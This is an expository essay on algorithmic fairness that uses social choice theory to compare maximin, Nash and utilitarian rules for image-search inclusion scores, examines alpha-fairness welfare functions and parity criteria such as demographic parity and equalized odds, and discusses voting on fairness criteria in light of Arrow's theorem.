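Some rules need more than a comparability assumption to justify them. Comparing only welfare levels allows maximin, but it also allows ranking options by the welfare of the median person or the best-off person. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains that maximin follows only with an added equity requirement that people with lower welfare count for at least as much as people with higher welfare. The Nash rule needs an exception to one of Arrow's conditions because its ranking of two options also depends on a baseline.

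Hall and colleagues apply the table to a power grid that cannot accept all the electricity from its customers' solar panels. If the customers have identical panels and pay the same tariff, the operator can compare their losses and minimize the total electricity they give up. If the operator can tell only who is worst affected, it can minimize the largest individual cut. If it cannot verify how much each customer loses from a cut, the Nash rule is suitable, because exaggerating one customer's losses by a constant factor does not change the result.

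*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) therefore objects to describing Nash as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. A trade-off implies that one person's gain can be weighed against another's, and Nash is attractive because it does not require this comparison.

In the search for "scientist", changing the divisor from 100 to 50 turns each age score *s* into 2*s* − 1. A full point on the age scale then stands for 50 years instead of 100, and the scale's zero point shifts, while the other scales stay the same. All three rules, as Mitchell and colleagues define them, can be affected by such a change. To justify maximin, one must be able to say whether skin type 3 is a worse match for type 6 than an age of 23 is for an age of 70. To justify the average, one must be able to say how many years of age difference equal one step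 in skin type. The average also treats all steps between skin types as equal, although the types are ordered categories. Nash allows each scale its own unit, but one still has to decide what counts as zero on each scale.

These comparisons are between attributes, whereas Sen's are between people. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the numbers in Sen's framework need not stand for utility, and that the framework can serve as a general method for decisions with several objectives. The mathematics therefore still applies, but the moral argument for a rule may not. One reason to adopt maximin is that it stops a society from leaving someone badly off so that others can gain. When "skin type" has the lowest score, no one is worse off than anyone else, because all the scores belong to the same viewer, who is the obvious person to ask how much each attribute matters.

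The theory fits better when one set of pictures has to serve several viewers. Suppose set P has inclusion scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 for three people, while set Q has 0.6 for each. P has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.6, but Q ranks higher under maximin and Nash because no one's score is very low. Choosing between the sets means choosing between people's interests. Mitchell and colleagues have this kind of case in mind when they say that an egalitarian rule can favor people whom a system serves badly.

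### Conclusions that do not depend on the scale

Sen (1999) argues that we can often reach a decision without being able to put everyone's welfare on an exact common scale. For example, we can accept that the emperor Nero's pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined suffering of the other Romans. Sen calls this partial comparability.

It also settles part of the search for "scientist". The woman in picture 1 is closer to the viewer than the woman in picture 2 in both skin type and age, and the two match her equally on gender. No choice of divisor can reverse this ranking, so picture 1 belongs in the set. Whether picture 2 or picture 3 should join it depends on how much the viewer cares about age compared with skin type. A system could ask her, or show all three pictures and let her choose.

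Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, identify a related problem with Sen's framework, which uses welfare numbers without recording the scale they were measured on. In their example, two people have welfare levels of 40 and 70 under one option, and 50 each under another. A society might prefer the first option because its total is higher. If everyone's welfare then fell by half, to 20 and 35 under the first option and 25 each under the second, the society might prefer the second to protect the worst-off person. But halving the unit of measurement as well would return the numbers to their original values, and a rule that used only the numbers would have to favor the first option again. Morreau and Weymark propose making the scale part of the input. An inclusion score of 0.5 for age likewise means little unless one knows how many years it represents.

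### Zero and negative scores

The Nash rule can also give the wrong ranking because inclusion scores can be negative. Suppose a viewer finds two pictures stereotypical and gives each a score of −0.5. Their product is 0.25, so their geometric mean is 0.5. Two pictures that represent the viewer somewhat well, with scores of 0.2 each, have a geometric mean of only 0.2, so the rule ranks the stereotypical pair higher.

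Negative scores would be common in some searches. For an insulting query such as "jerks", Mitchell and colleagues suggest multiplying the representativeness score by a negative number, because few people want to see themselves in the results. If that number is −0.5, two pictures of people who match the viewer get −0.5 each and a geometric mean of 0.5, while two pictures of people who do not match get 0. Nash would therefore fill the results with people like the viewer, which the adjustment is meant to prevent.

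The geometric mean also can't distinguish between sets that each contain a score of zero. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* points out that a single person with a welfare of 0 reduces both the Nash product and the minimum to 0, whatever the other values are. If a picture of a man scores 0 for a female viewer, a set of nineteen women and one man and a set of twenty men both have a geometric mean of 0. Maximin can still distinguish between them because it then compares the second-lowest scores.

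In the original theory, Nash's rule applies only to gains over a fixed baseline. D'Aspremont and Gevers define it for options that leave everyone better off than that baseline, and don't say how it ranks the others. One could repair the inclusion score by taking −1 as the baseline, which means adding 1 to every score before multiplying. The two stereotypical pictures would then each have a product of 0.25, and the other two would each have 1.44. But the new baseline can also change the ranking of positive scores. With a baseline of 0, the scores (0.4, 0.4) rank above (0.1, 0.9), because their products are 0.16 and 0.09. With a baseline of −1, they rank below, because the products are 1.96 and 2.09.

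No other formula can avoid the difficulty while keeping Nash's main advantage of allowing a separate unit for each scale. Weymark and Tsui (1997), in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities*, studied rules with this property. They assumed that raising every score makes an option better and that small changes in the scores do not cause sudden jumps in the ranking. If all scores are positive or zero, such a rule must multiply them, possibly giving some more weight than others. If negative scores are possible, it must rank options by one person's score alone.

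A step in Nebel's (2023) simpler proof, from *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities*, shows why. Suppose a rule ranks the scores (−0.1, 0.9) above (0, 0). Because the units are arbitrary, multiplying the first score by 9 and dividing the second by 9 cannot change the ranking, so the rule must also rank (−0.9, 0.1) above (0, 0). It therefore cannot accept a mild stereotype in exchange for a strong match without also accepting a severe stereotype in exchange for a weak one.

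A simpler approach would be to count the negative scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "head-count" rule, similar to a common measure of poverty, which favors the option that puts fewer people below zero. It requires agreement only about where zero lies. For inclusion scores, the rule would count the pictures that a viewer finds stereotypical, with another rule to break ties. A mildly irritating picture would count the same as a deeply insulting one, but two stereotypical pictures would not produce a good result.

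### The survey of picture sets

In Mitchell and colleagues' survey on diversity and inclusion, people compared four kinds of picture set for each occupation: both diverse and inclusive, only diverse, only inclusive, and neither. They could also answer that two sets were about the same. The researchers repeated some questions in reverse order and discarded inconsistent answers.

Diversity and inclusion overlapped for respondents, who rated even the sets that were only diverse as more inclusive than diverse. They still distinguished the two somewhat, since the gap between the ratings was larger for the sets that were only inclusive, especially among women.

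The survey provides some support for treating diversity and inclusion as separate concepts, but it did not test whether people's choices followed any of the aggregation rules (average, minimum or geometric mean). The researchers put the sets together by hand and asked how inclusive each set was in general, although the inclusion score measures how well a set represents a particular viewer. A better test would show people pairs of sets that the rules rank differently and ask which set represents them better.

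### What the rules leave to the scores

All three rules combine existing scores, and none requires equal selection rates. Suppose the search for "scientist" also finds an equally relevant picture of a 70-year-old man with skin type 6. He scores 0 for gender and 1 for both skin and age. With the original divisor of 100, each rule still favors the same two women as before. The software then selects two of the three women but not the man, which violates demographic parity. It also violates equalized odds if relevance counts as the true outcome, because all four pictures are relevant.

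Maximin leads to demographic parity if each group's score is its selection rate. In the training program with 220 places, the lower of the two rates is highest when both are 22 percent. But this result depends on the choice of score. If the score were the number of qualified people selected from each group, the same rule would lead to selecting 180 qualified people from group *a* and 40 from group *b*, which satisfies neither demographic parity nor equalized odds.

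The rules can at most preserve information already in the scores, so they cannot add the cultural meaning that critics find missing, either. If software gives every picture of a woman a gender score of 1 for a female viewer, then the toys, cartoons and wartime posters in the building-site example all score 1, and their average, minimum and geometric mean are also 1. If the viewer herself gives the toys a score of −0.5, the average and the minimum both fall, because her score reflects her knowledge that something is wrong with the pictures.

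Viewers' own scores have limits too. Sen warns that people who have long lived with deprivation may adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their satisfaction can hide how badly off they are. Similarly, a woman who has rarely seen scientists who look like her might give a high score to a weak match.

A defender of the rules can reply that any system with several criteria has to combine them somehow, and that a named rule makes the value judgment explicit. If a search company says it uses maximin, its users know that a good match in one respect will not make up for a poor one in another, and they can object. Hall and colleagues want designers to state the comparability assumption and the rule's parameters as well. For the "scientist" search, this would mean stating that one step in skin type counts as much as 17 years of age. That figure seems hard to justify, but publishing it would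 at least let people challenge it. As d'Aspremont and Gevers observe, the theory can show which value judgments are compatible, but it cannot do much to settle a dispute between people who start from different ones.

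## Deriving fairness criteria from a social welfare function

When the scores measure how well off people are after a decision, a rule such as the average or the minimum becomes a social welfare function, a formula that assigns a single value to each distribution of welfare. Several researchers want to use such a function to decide when demographic parity or equalized odds is worth having. An institution would find the selection that maximizes social welfare, then check whether it satisfies either criterion.

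### Why parity may need a further justification

When base rates differ, an institution whose selection beats a lottery has to choose between demographic parity and equalized odds. A third common criterion, predictive rate parity, makes the choice harder. It requires the selected people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, *A* = *b*)

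The firm that satisfies equalized odds by interviewing 34 men and 13 women violates predictive rate parity, because 88 percent of the men it interviews are qualified (30 of 34), compared with 77 percent of the women (10 of 13).

None of the formulas determines which one to give up. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) cites Amartya Sen's remark that nearly all theories of fairness call for equality of something, so the dispute is about what to equalize.

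The criteria also don't measure how a decision affects people. *When fairness metrics fail* (Fadina and Schmidt, 2024) describes a hypothetical college where a completed degree is worth 170,000 in money to a student and every other outcome is worth nothing. Suppose the college admits 80 percent of applicants from each of two groups, but admitted students in one group are 20 percentage points more likely to graduate. Demographic parity holds, yet applicants from that group can expect to gain 27,200 more on average (0.8 × 0.2 × 170,000). To close this gap, the college would have to help more students in the other group graduate, but comparing admission rates wouldn't reveal this.

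Parity can also hide inequality within groups. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) points out that two systems can satisfy the same parity constraint even though one concentrates its benefits on a small elite in each group.

A welfare function addresses all these problems by comparing selections on one standard, their effects on people's lives. Someone choosing between two parity criteria can then ask which leads to better effects.

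### Alpha fairness

Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a family of welfare functions called alpha fairness, which other scholars have defended with axioms and bargaining models over some 70 years. If *u*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*, and all these numbers are positive, then

*W*(*u*) = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

*W*(*u*) = Σ log *u*ᵢ, for α = 1

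The number α determines how much priority goes to people who are badly off. At α = 0 the formula is a plain sum, so it ranks selections the same way as the utilitarian average. At α = 1 it ranks them the same way as the Nash rule, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin. The three rules that Mitchell's group applied to pictures are therefore special or limiting cases of this formula.

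Suppose an institution has one place, which it can give to a person whose welfare would rise from 10 to 14 or to one whose welfare would rise from 4 to 6. Under the utilitarian rule, the first person gets the place, because they would gain 4 units and the second person would gain 2. At α = 1, the first person's gain counts as log 14 − log 10 = 0.336 and the second person's as log 6 − log 4 = 0.405, so the second person gets the place. The choice switches from the first person to the second when α rises above about 0.79.

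### When parity maximizes welfare

Hooker and Leben found that making selections to maximize alpha fairness can justify demographic parity or equalized odds under certain conditions, but frequently requires departing from both.

A simple model helps explain this result. Suppose that the number of places is fixed and that we know each person's welfare with and without a place. Because alpha fairness is a sum over individuals, we maximize it by selecting the people whose places would add most to the sum. This amounts to a single cutoff for everyone, whatever their group.

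If the two groups have the same mix of starting points and gains, then the same share of each group is above the cutoff, so demographic parity holds. Equalized odds holds if the two groups have the same mix among their qualified members and the same mix among their unqualified members. When the groups differ in either respect, their rates will usually differ too.

The result can be far from parity, as in the training program with 220 places, where 400 of the 800 applicants from *a* and 40 of the 200 from *b* are qualified. Suppose everyone in *a* starts at 10, and a place would raise a qualified person to 14 and an unqualified one to 11. Everyone in *b* starts at 4, and a place would raise a qualified person to 6 and an unqualified one to 4.5.

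| α | From *a* | From *b* | Selection rates | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 0 | 27.5% and 0% | 220 |
| 1 | 180 | 40 | 22.5% and 20% | 220 |
| 3 | 20 | 200 | 2.5% and 100% | 60 |

None of these selections satisfies demographic parity or equalized odds. At α = 1, the program takes every qualified person in *b* before anyone from *a*, because people in *b* start out worse off. At α = 3, it takes even unqualified people in *b* before anyone from *a*. The split of 176 and 44 that demographic parity requires is among the best selections only at an α of about 2.03. At that value, a place for a qualified person in *a* adds as much to social welfare as a place for an unqualified person in *b*, so many different splits are equally good.

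If the groups differ only in their base rates, the welfare function permits equalized odds but does not require it. Suppose everyone starts at 10, and a place would raise any qualified person to 14 and any unqualified person to 11. Every selection of 220 qualified people then has the same social welfare, including the one that satisfies equalized odds, with 200 from *a* and 20 from *b*.

Hooker and Leben also conclude that predictive rate parity has limited use. In the training program, it holds whenever everyone selected is qualified, whether the program takes 200 people from *a* and 20 from *b*, 180 and 40, or 219 and 1. It therefore cannot help decide between selections that differ greatly in welfare. Enforcing it can also have perverse effects when predictions are imperfect. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) shows that a court could find it optimal to release the defendants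 with the highest risk of reoffending in one group, because this makes that group's rate match the other's.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

A welfare function with a positive α favors equality, other things being equal. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, justify this preference with a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. In it, a person chooses a decision system without knowing which of the affected people they will turn out to be. A cautious person would avoid systems that treat some people very badly, because they might turn out to be one of those people.

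Heidari and colleagues illustrate the idea with four systems that give benefits to five people:

| System | Benefits | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 |

A cautious chooser prefers A to B and C to D, because the average benefit is the same within each pair but A and C distribute it more equally. A measure of inequality ranks these pairs the same way, but it also ranks A above D. Behind the veil, most people would choose D over A, because D gives one person slightly less and everyone else considerably more. Alpha fairness also ranks D above A unless α is above about 65.

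The researchers support their formula with axioms as well. A welfare function should rise if everyone becomes better off. It should ignore who has which benefit, and it should ignore anyone whose benefit is the same under both options. Multiplying everyone's benefit by the same number should not change the ranking. The only continuous functions that satisfy all four axioms are sums of powers or logarithms, as in alpha fairness. (Heidari and colleagues use the letter α for the exponent itself, so their α is 1 minus the one used here.)

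In experiments, they trained systems to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a chosen minimum. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, they assigned a benefit of 0 to people the system wrongly classified unfavorably, 1 to people it classified correctly, and 1.5 to people it wrongly classified favorably. Raising the minimum reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed the gaps in error rates between racial groups. The effect on demographic parity was less consistent. With data on crime in American communities, the system reached high welfare mainly by adding the same amount to every prediction, which doesn't change the gap between group averages.

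The COMPAS experiment also shows a limitation of the welfare sum, which leaves out future victims of crime. If favorable decisions are unlimited, welfare is highest when everyone gets one, so without the accuracy goal the system would classify every defendant as low risk. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) lists deciding whose welfare counts among the difficulties of judging fairness by outcomes, along with deciding how much weight to give the distant future.

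Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, asked whether a person behind the veil of ignorance could ever adopt a parity criterion as a general rule. In their example, most members of one group need a medical treatment and most members of another, equally large group do not. The doctor knows only which group a patient belongs to. If "most" means 90 percent, treating everyone in the first group and no one in the second is the right decision for 90 percent of each group. Equalized odds requires the doctor to treat both groups at the same rate, which is the right decision for only half of all patients. Allowing a small gap between the rates doesn't solve the problem, because the best policy has the largest gap possible.

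They then proved that for any designer who maximizes accuracy under a parity constraint and any designer who maximizes welfare from behind the veil, there is some population for which the two choose differently. This holds as long as people differ in which decision is good for them. The two designers can still agree in particular cases. If 90 percent of both groups needed the treatment, treating everyone would maximize welfare and satisfy equalized odds. Liang and Lu conclude that parity's defenders need a justification other than the veil of ignorance, but not that parity is misguided.

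### When more parity leaves everyone worse off

Hu and Chen made a more damaging discovery. They studied a classifier that separates people with a straight line, or its equivalent in higher dimensions, and gives everyone on one side a favorable label, such as loan approval. A tolerance ε limits how strongly a person's position relative to the line may depend on their group. Hu and Chen measured each group's welfare as the share of its members who get the favorable label.

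Lowering ε tightens the constraint and moves the line. At first the line may not cross anyone, so the classifier fits the data less well but nobody's label changes. When it crosses someone, that person may lose a favorable label without anyone else gaining one. Hu and Chen proved that a stricter constraint can in this way make both groups and the decision maker worse off. In an experiment with the Adult data set of census records, the welfare of men and women rose and fell irregularly as ε changed, and some stricter settings were worse for both than looser ones.

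They conclude that always preferring the "fairer" classifier violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should choose an option that everyone prefers. This result does not show that parity usually harms people, and it holds only if the number of favorable labels can fall, as with loans. In a program with exactly 220 places, one group can lose places only if another gains them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' theorem about admissions does cover fixed places, but they evaluate policies by the committee's goals instead of the applicants' welfare.

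*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) considers pricing by a seller who estimates demand with a model whose errors must be similar in size across groups. Two versions of the model can satisfy this constraint equally well, but as the constraint tightens, consumer benefit and total social welfare rise under one version and fall under the other. One cannot tell from the degree of parity alone which version the seller has chosen.

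Parity can also do harm when a "favorable" decision is bad for the person who receives it. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, imagine a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them severe side effects. They measure the outcomes in years of healthy life lost:

- An untreated patient loses 0.4 years.
- A treated patient without side effects loses nothing.
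- A treated patient with side effects loses 0.8 years.

Treatment helps, on average, only if a patient's chance of avoiding side effects is above 50 percent. Suppose the hospital treats exactly the patients above that threshold, and fewer members of a minority group qualify because they are more prone to side effects. To achieve demographic parity, the hospital could treat more minority patients, such as someone with a 30 percent chance of avoiding side effects, whose expected loss would rise from 0.4 to 0.56 years. It could also refuse treatment to majority patients who would benefit. Doing some of each would make both groups worse off.

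### Parity criteria as special cases

Baumann and colleagues show that each parity criterion follows from a view about distributive justice, if one specifies four things: how much people benefit from a decision, which groups to compare, which people have an equal claim to the benefit, and what pattern the distribution should have. The parity criteria all use the same pattern, equal average benefit for each group, but differ in their assumptions about claims and benefits.

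| Criterion | Who has an equal claim | Assumption about benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | A place is worth the same to qualified and unqualified people |
| Equalized odds | People with the same true outcome | A place may be worth more to qualified people, but not more to one group |
| Predictive rate parity | People who were selected | A place is worth different amounts to qualified and unqualified people, but not more to one group |

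In the table, demographic parity is appropriate for the training program if all 1,000 applicants have an equal claim to a place and would benefit equally from one, so a defender of parity can argue for these two conditions. Someone who thinks that only qualified applicants have a claim should compare selection rates among those applicants only. The last row is harder to defend because it bases people's claims on the decision being evaluated.

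Other patterns are possible. Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, prioritarianism gives that group extra weight, and sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum. An institution could also avoid the problem in the cancer example by requiring equality only when doing so makes no group worse off.

*Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends this approach to work out how much an institution must sacrifice for each degree of fairness. It considers every yes-or-no decision rule that can be based on the available information, and looks for those that cannot be made fairer without serving the institution's goals less well. For all the patterns it studies, the best rules apply a cutoff to each person's chance of success, which may differ between groups. This analysis is useful in discrimination cases, where a court may ask whether an employer could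 have reached the same goals with less inequality.

But they also found that the best policy sometimes selects the people in a group who are least likely to succeed. This can happen when the fairness score accounts for the consequences of decisions, so measuring welfare instead of selection rates does not guarantee results that most people would consider fair.

### Where the welfare numbers come from

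No record shows that a training place will raise someone's welfare from 4 to 6, so critics can object that such numbers are invented. Fadina and Schmidt proved that if two groups' rates of correct decisions differ at all, one can choose welfare numbers that make the difference in average welfare as large as one likes. A consultant who wanted to find unfairness, or to hide it, could do so through the choice of numbers.

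One reply is that parity implicitly makes the same kind of assumption. Demographic parity treats a loan as equally good for a borrower who will repay it and one who will go bankrupt. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* similarly argues that maximizing accuracy implicitly assumes everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction. Some people prefer an incorrect one, and *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a high-risk defendant who would rather be mistaken for a low-risk one.

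Hu and Chen propose inferring an institution's values from its decisions. If an institution gives one place to a person who gains 4 units of benefit and another to a person who gains 2, their formula implies that the institution gives each unit twice as much weight for the second person. People can then debate whether that weighting is right, though they still need an estimate of what each person gains.

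Researchers can also try to find out what people gain. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes letting people bid for accurate predictions, with payments designed around the fact that only they know how much accuracy is worth to them. However, a rich person can bid more than a poor one for the same benefit, which would be a serious flaw in a system meant to help disadvantaged groups. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) would ask experts to assess well-being, but acknowledges that the people affected may disagree with them. It suggests that parity metrics may be tempting because they let users avoid such choices.

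A rough estimate is sometimes enough. Fadina and Schmidt showed that if no relevant difference in welfare exceeds *K* and no relevant difference in probability between the groups exceeds ε, the gap in average welfare is at most 3ε*K*. In the college example, if the groups' probabilities were within one percentage point of each other, the gap would be at most 5,100.

The objection is more serious for some subjects than for others. Doctors have established measures of healthy life, and lenders can estimate the cost of a default. No comparable measure exists for what a wheelchair user gains when an image search for "bride" includes someone like her. A welfare function is therefore much easier to apply to medical treatment or credit than to the diversity of a set of pictures.

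### The choice of α

In the training program, group *b* gets 0, 40 or 200 places depending on α. An institution could therefore decide how many places to give *b* and then choose an α that produces that number.

The axioms limit the choice to one family of functions but do not determine the value of α. Heidari and colleagues' thought experiment suggests a way to set α independently, since α can represent how cautious a person would be behind the veil. But people differ in how much risk they accept, and someone who would gamble with their own prospects might still think it wrong to leave others badly off.

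An institution can check whether a different α would change its decision. The split of 180 and 40 is best for every α between about 0.79 and 2.03, so people who disagree considerably about priority for the badly off can still agree on that split if their values of α all fall within this range. The test would be less reassuring if the welfare numbers were also in doubt, since changing them would shift the range.

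### How a disadvantage arose

Alpha fairness uses only people's welfare under each option. Suppose two applicants both start at a welfare of 4 and would rise to 6. One is poor because employers discriminated against her, and the other because he lost an inheritance at a casino. The formula gives them the same priority, although many people would say that only the first has a claim to redress.

Baumann and colleagues' framework can distinguish between the two because it allows claims to depend on desert or need. But a theory of who deserves what would then determine the answer, and the welfare function would only apply that theory.

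*Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that schools buy to identify struggling students, summarizes a broader, structural argument by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh that even a fair distribution may have little social significance if the underlying power relations stay the same. On this view, the program's managers could divide the 220 places perfectly without changing the reasons why a fifth of group *b* is qualified, compared with half of group *a*.

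Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that researchers have too often treated people as isolated data points. Many systems work through networks and rankings, where what happens to one person affects others. For example, a navigation app may choose good routes for its users while steering foot traffic away from one neighborhood's shops. Similarly, when a ranking is built from repeated comparisons between people, it can reproduce the prejudices of those making the comparisons while appearing to reflect merit.

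A defender of the welfare function can include the shopkeepers' losses in the sum and add new options, such as changing the app's routes or improving the schools that group *b* attends. If better schools would do more good than 220 training places, the function will rank them higher. This reasonably answers the claim that a welfare function must accept existing institutions, but somebody first has to notice the shopkeepers and propose the schools. An analyst who starts with a table of applicants and a fixed number of places is unlikely to do either, and using a welfare function doesn't make it more likely.

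### Groups and cultural recognition

Alpha fairness doesn't refer to groups. It passes the name-swapping test, as demographic parity does, because it ignores who has which level of welfare, but unlike parity it can favor a disadvantaged group. At α = 1, the program gives priority to the qualified people in *b* because they are worse off, and would do the same for anyone in *a* who was equally badly off. Some people will see this as an advantage, especially where the law forbids decisions based on race, but others will object that group membership matters in its own right.

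A social welfare function can include groups explicitly. Liang and Lu describe a person behind the veil of ignorance who first learns their group and only then their position within it. If this person worries mainly about ending up in a worse-off group, they will want to equalize the groups' average welfare. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) applies alpha fairness twice, first within each group and then across the groups' scores.

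The two approaches can conflict. Suppose one group has two people with welfare levels of 10 and 4, and another has two people at 6 each. If one extra unit is available, alpha fairness with α = 1 gives it to the person at 4, who is worst off. A formula that applies the logarithm to the group averages, which are 7 and 6, gives it to someone in the second group. A supporter of the group formula has to justify favoring a person at 6 over a person at 4.

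Cultural recognition is harder to include. A woman's welfare score could be lowered if an image search shows women builders only as toys, but the score would not capture what is demeaning about the pictures. It would also allow a large enough benefit, such as a better-paid job, to outweigh the insult. Some philosophers and economists prefer Sen's capability approach, which considers what people are able to do and be instead of how much welfare they have. According to the 2022 framework, however, an objective measure of well-being can include freedom and autonomy if the people involved agree on how to measure them. Such agreement seems unlikely for recognition, given how much participants in the South Asian workshops disagreed about pictures of their own cultures.

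People who use a system may also have concerns unrelated to how it distributes benefits. Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, studied recommendations at Kiva, a nonprofit that arranges small loans for people with little access to finance. They found that comparing how much different parties receive did not capture everything stakeholders considered unfair. They used organizational justice, a framework that covers distribution along with other concerns, to develop measures for Kiva's staff to discuss.

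### Rights and welfare

A formula that adds up welfare can justify a serious wrong to one person if enough others benefit. A high α makes this less likely because it gives great weight to anyone who would end up badly off. But it protects people only because their welfare is low, so even maximin may allow the state to take a rich person's property without cause.

Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, which judges a distribution by whether people acquired their holdings justly, conflicts with any approach that derives fairness criteria from a social welfare function. The 2022 framework cannot accommodate Nozick's view, which is an acknowledged limitation.

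The objection applies equally to parity criteria, so it gives no reason to prefer them to welfare. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that nearly all parity criteria are comparative, whereas some injustices don't depend on how others fare. For example, a court that convicts innocent people at the same rate in every group satisfies the equal false positive rate condition of equalized odds, but each of those people has still suffered an injustice.

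The usual reply is that an institution can first rule out options that violate anyone's rights, then use a welfare function to choose among the rest. Most hospitals already work this way, since they do not treat competent adults without consent even when treatment would clearly benefit them. This approach makes the welfare function compatible with rights, but it means that fairness cannot be derived entirely from welfare, because the function cannot determine which rights people have. If people have a right not to lose a place because of their race, the institution may have to reject some of the group-specific cutoffs that Wilms and Heitz found optimal.

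## Letting affected people decide by vote

An institution that uses a social welfare function has to estimate people's welfare and decide how much priority to give the badly off, neither of which voting requires. Social choice theory includes the study of voting rules, which combine people's rankings of several options into a collective choice. The people a system affects could use such a rule to choose between demographic parity, equalized odds and other criteria, instead of leaving the designer to decide what counts as fair.

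### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people have to choose a criterion for the training program with 220 places, and they rank the options as follows:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from group *b* | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity |
| Applicant from group *a* | Equalized odds | Predictive rate parity | Demographic parity |
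| Local employer | Predictive rate parity | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |

Two of the three voters prefer demographic parity to equalized odds, two prefer equalized odds to predictive rate parity, and two prefer predictive rate parity to demographic parity. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the first vote is between demographic parity and equalized odds, demographic parity wins and then loses to predictive rate parity. If the first vote is between equalized odds and predictive rate parity, the final winner is demographic parity.

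Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
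- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- Nondictatorship: there is no single person whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which with three options gives two points for each first place and one for each second place, fails the fifth. Suppose three voters rank demographic parity first, equalized odds second and predictive rate parity third, while two voters rank equalized odds first, predictive rate parity second and demographic parity third. Equalized odds beats demographic parity by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then move predictive rate parity to last place, demographic parity beats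 equalized odds by 8 points to 7, although no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. Others reply that a good voting rule need not meet all five conditions. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, or to rules that use information beyond rankings, such as the welfare comparisons Sen proposed.

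It also does not apply if people's preferences are similar enough in structure. Suppose the voters choose how many of the 220 places go to group *b*, and each has a favorite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd, and that the median voter's favorite wins. If three voters favor 20, 44 and 110 places, they choose 44, the number that demographic parity requires. Black's result doesn't apply to the three people in the table, because their preferences are not all single-peaked in any ordering of the criteria: whichever criterion is in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

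### Conflicts between people and conflicts between formulas

Arrow's theorem is easy to confuse with a separate result about fairness measures. When base rates differ between groups, no selection that does better than a lottery can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for systems that give people scores.

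This conflict is arithmetic. It depends on groups having different base rates and would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing. Arrow's problem requires people to rank the options differently and does not depend on base rates. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) describes its results on incompatible fairness criteria as reminiscent of Arrow's theorem, but the two are alike only in that several attractive conditions cannot hold together. The statistical conflict may matter less in practice than in theory. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) argues that practitioners can do well on several fairness metrics at once much more often than people had believed.

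The two problems can still combine. For example, one voter might want demographic parity and equalized odds, and accept a lottery to get both. A second might want demographic parity and a screening that beats a lottery, and a third might want equalized odds and a screening that beats a lottery. The program could satisfy any one of these voters. If they vote on each goal separately, all three goals pass by two votes to one, but no program can achieve all three when base rates differ. A workable ballot would have to list achievable combinations of goals instead of separate goals.

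### The case for a vote

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, point out that a few people currently make most of the important choices in developing AI systems, though many others have a legitimate interest in them. They propose letting those others vote at many stages, including on whether to build a system at all. For example, people might accept software that filters job applications only if it showed sufficiently little bias, so they would vote in advance on which metrics it must satisfy and how strictly.

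For the second of these votes, Bachmann and colleagues suggest rules based on the median, because a median limits the influence of extreme answers. Suppose five people say the largest acceptable gap between two groups' selection rates is 0, 2, 5, 10 and 50 percentage points. If the last person answered 100 instead of 50, the median would still be 5, but the average would rise from 13.4 to 23.4.

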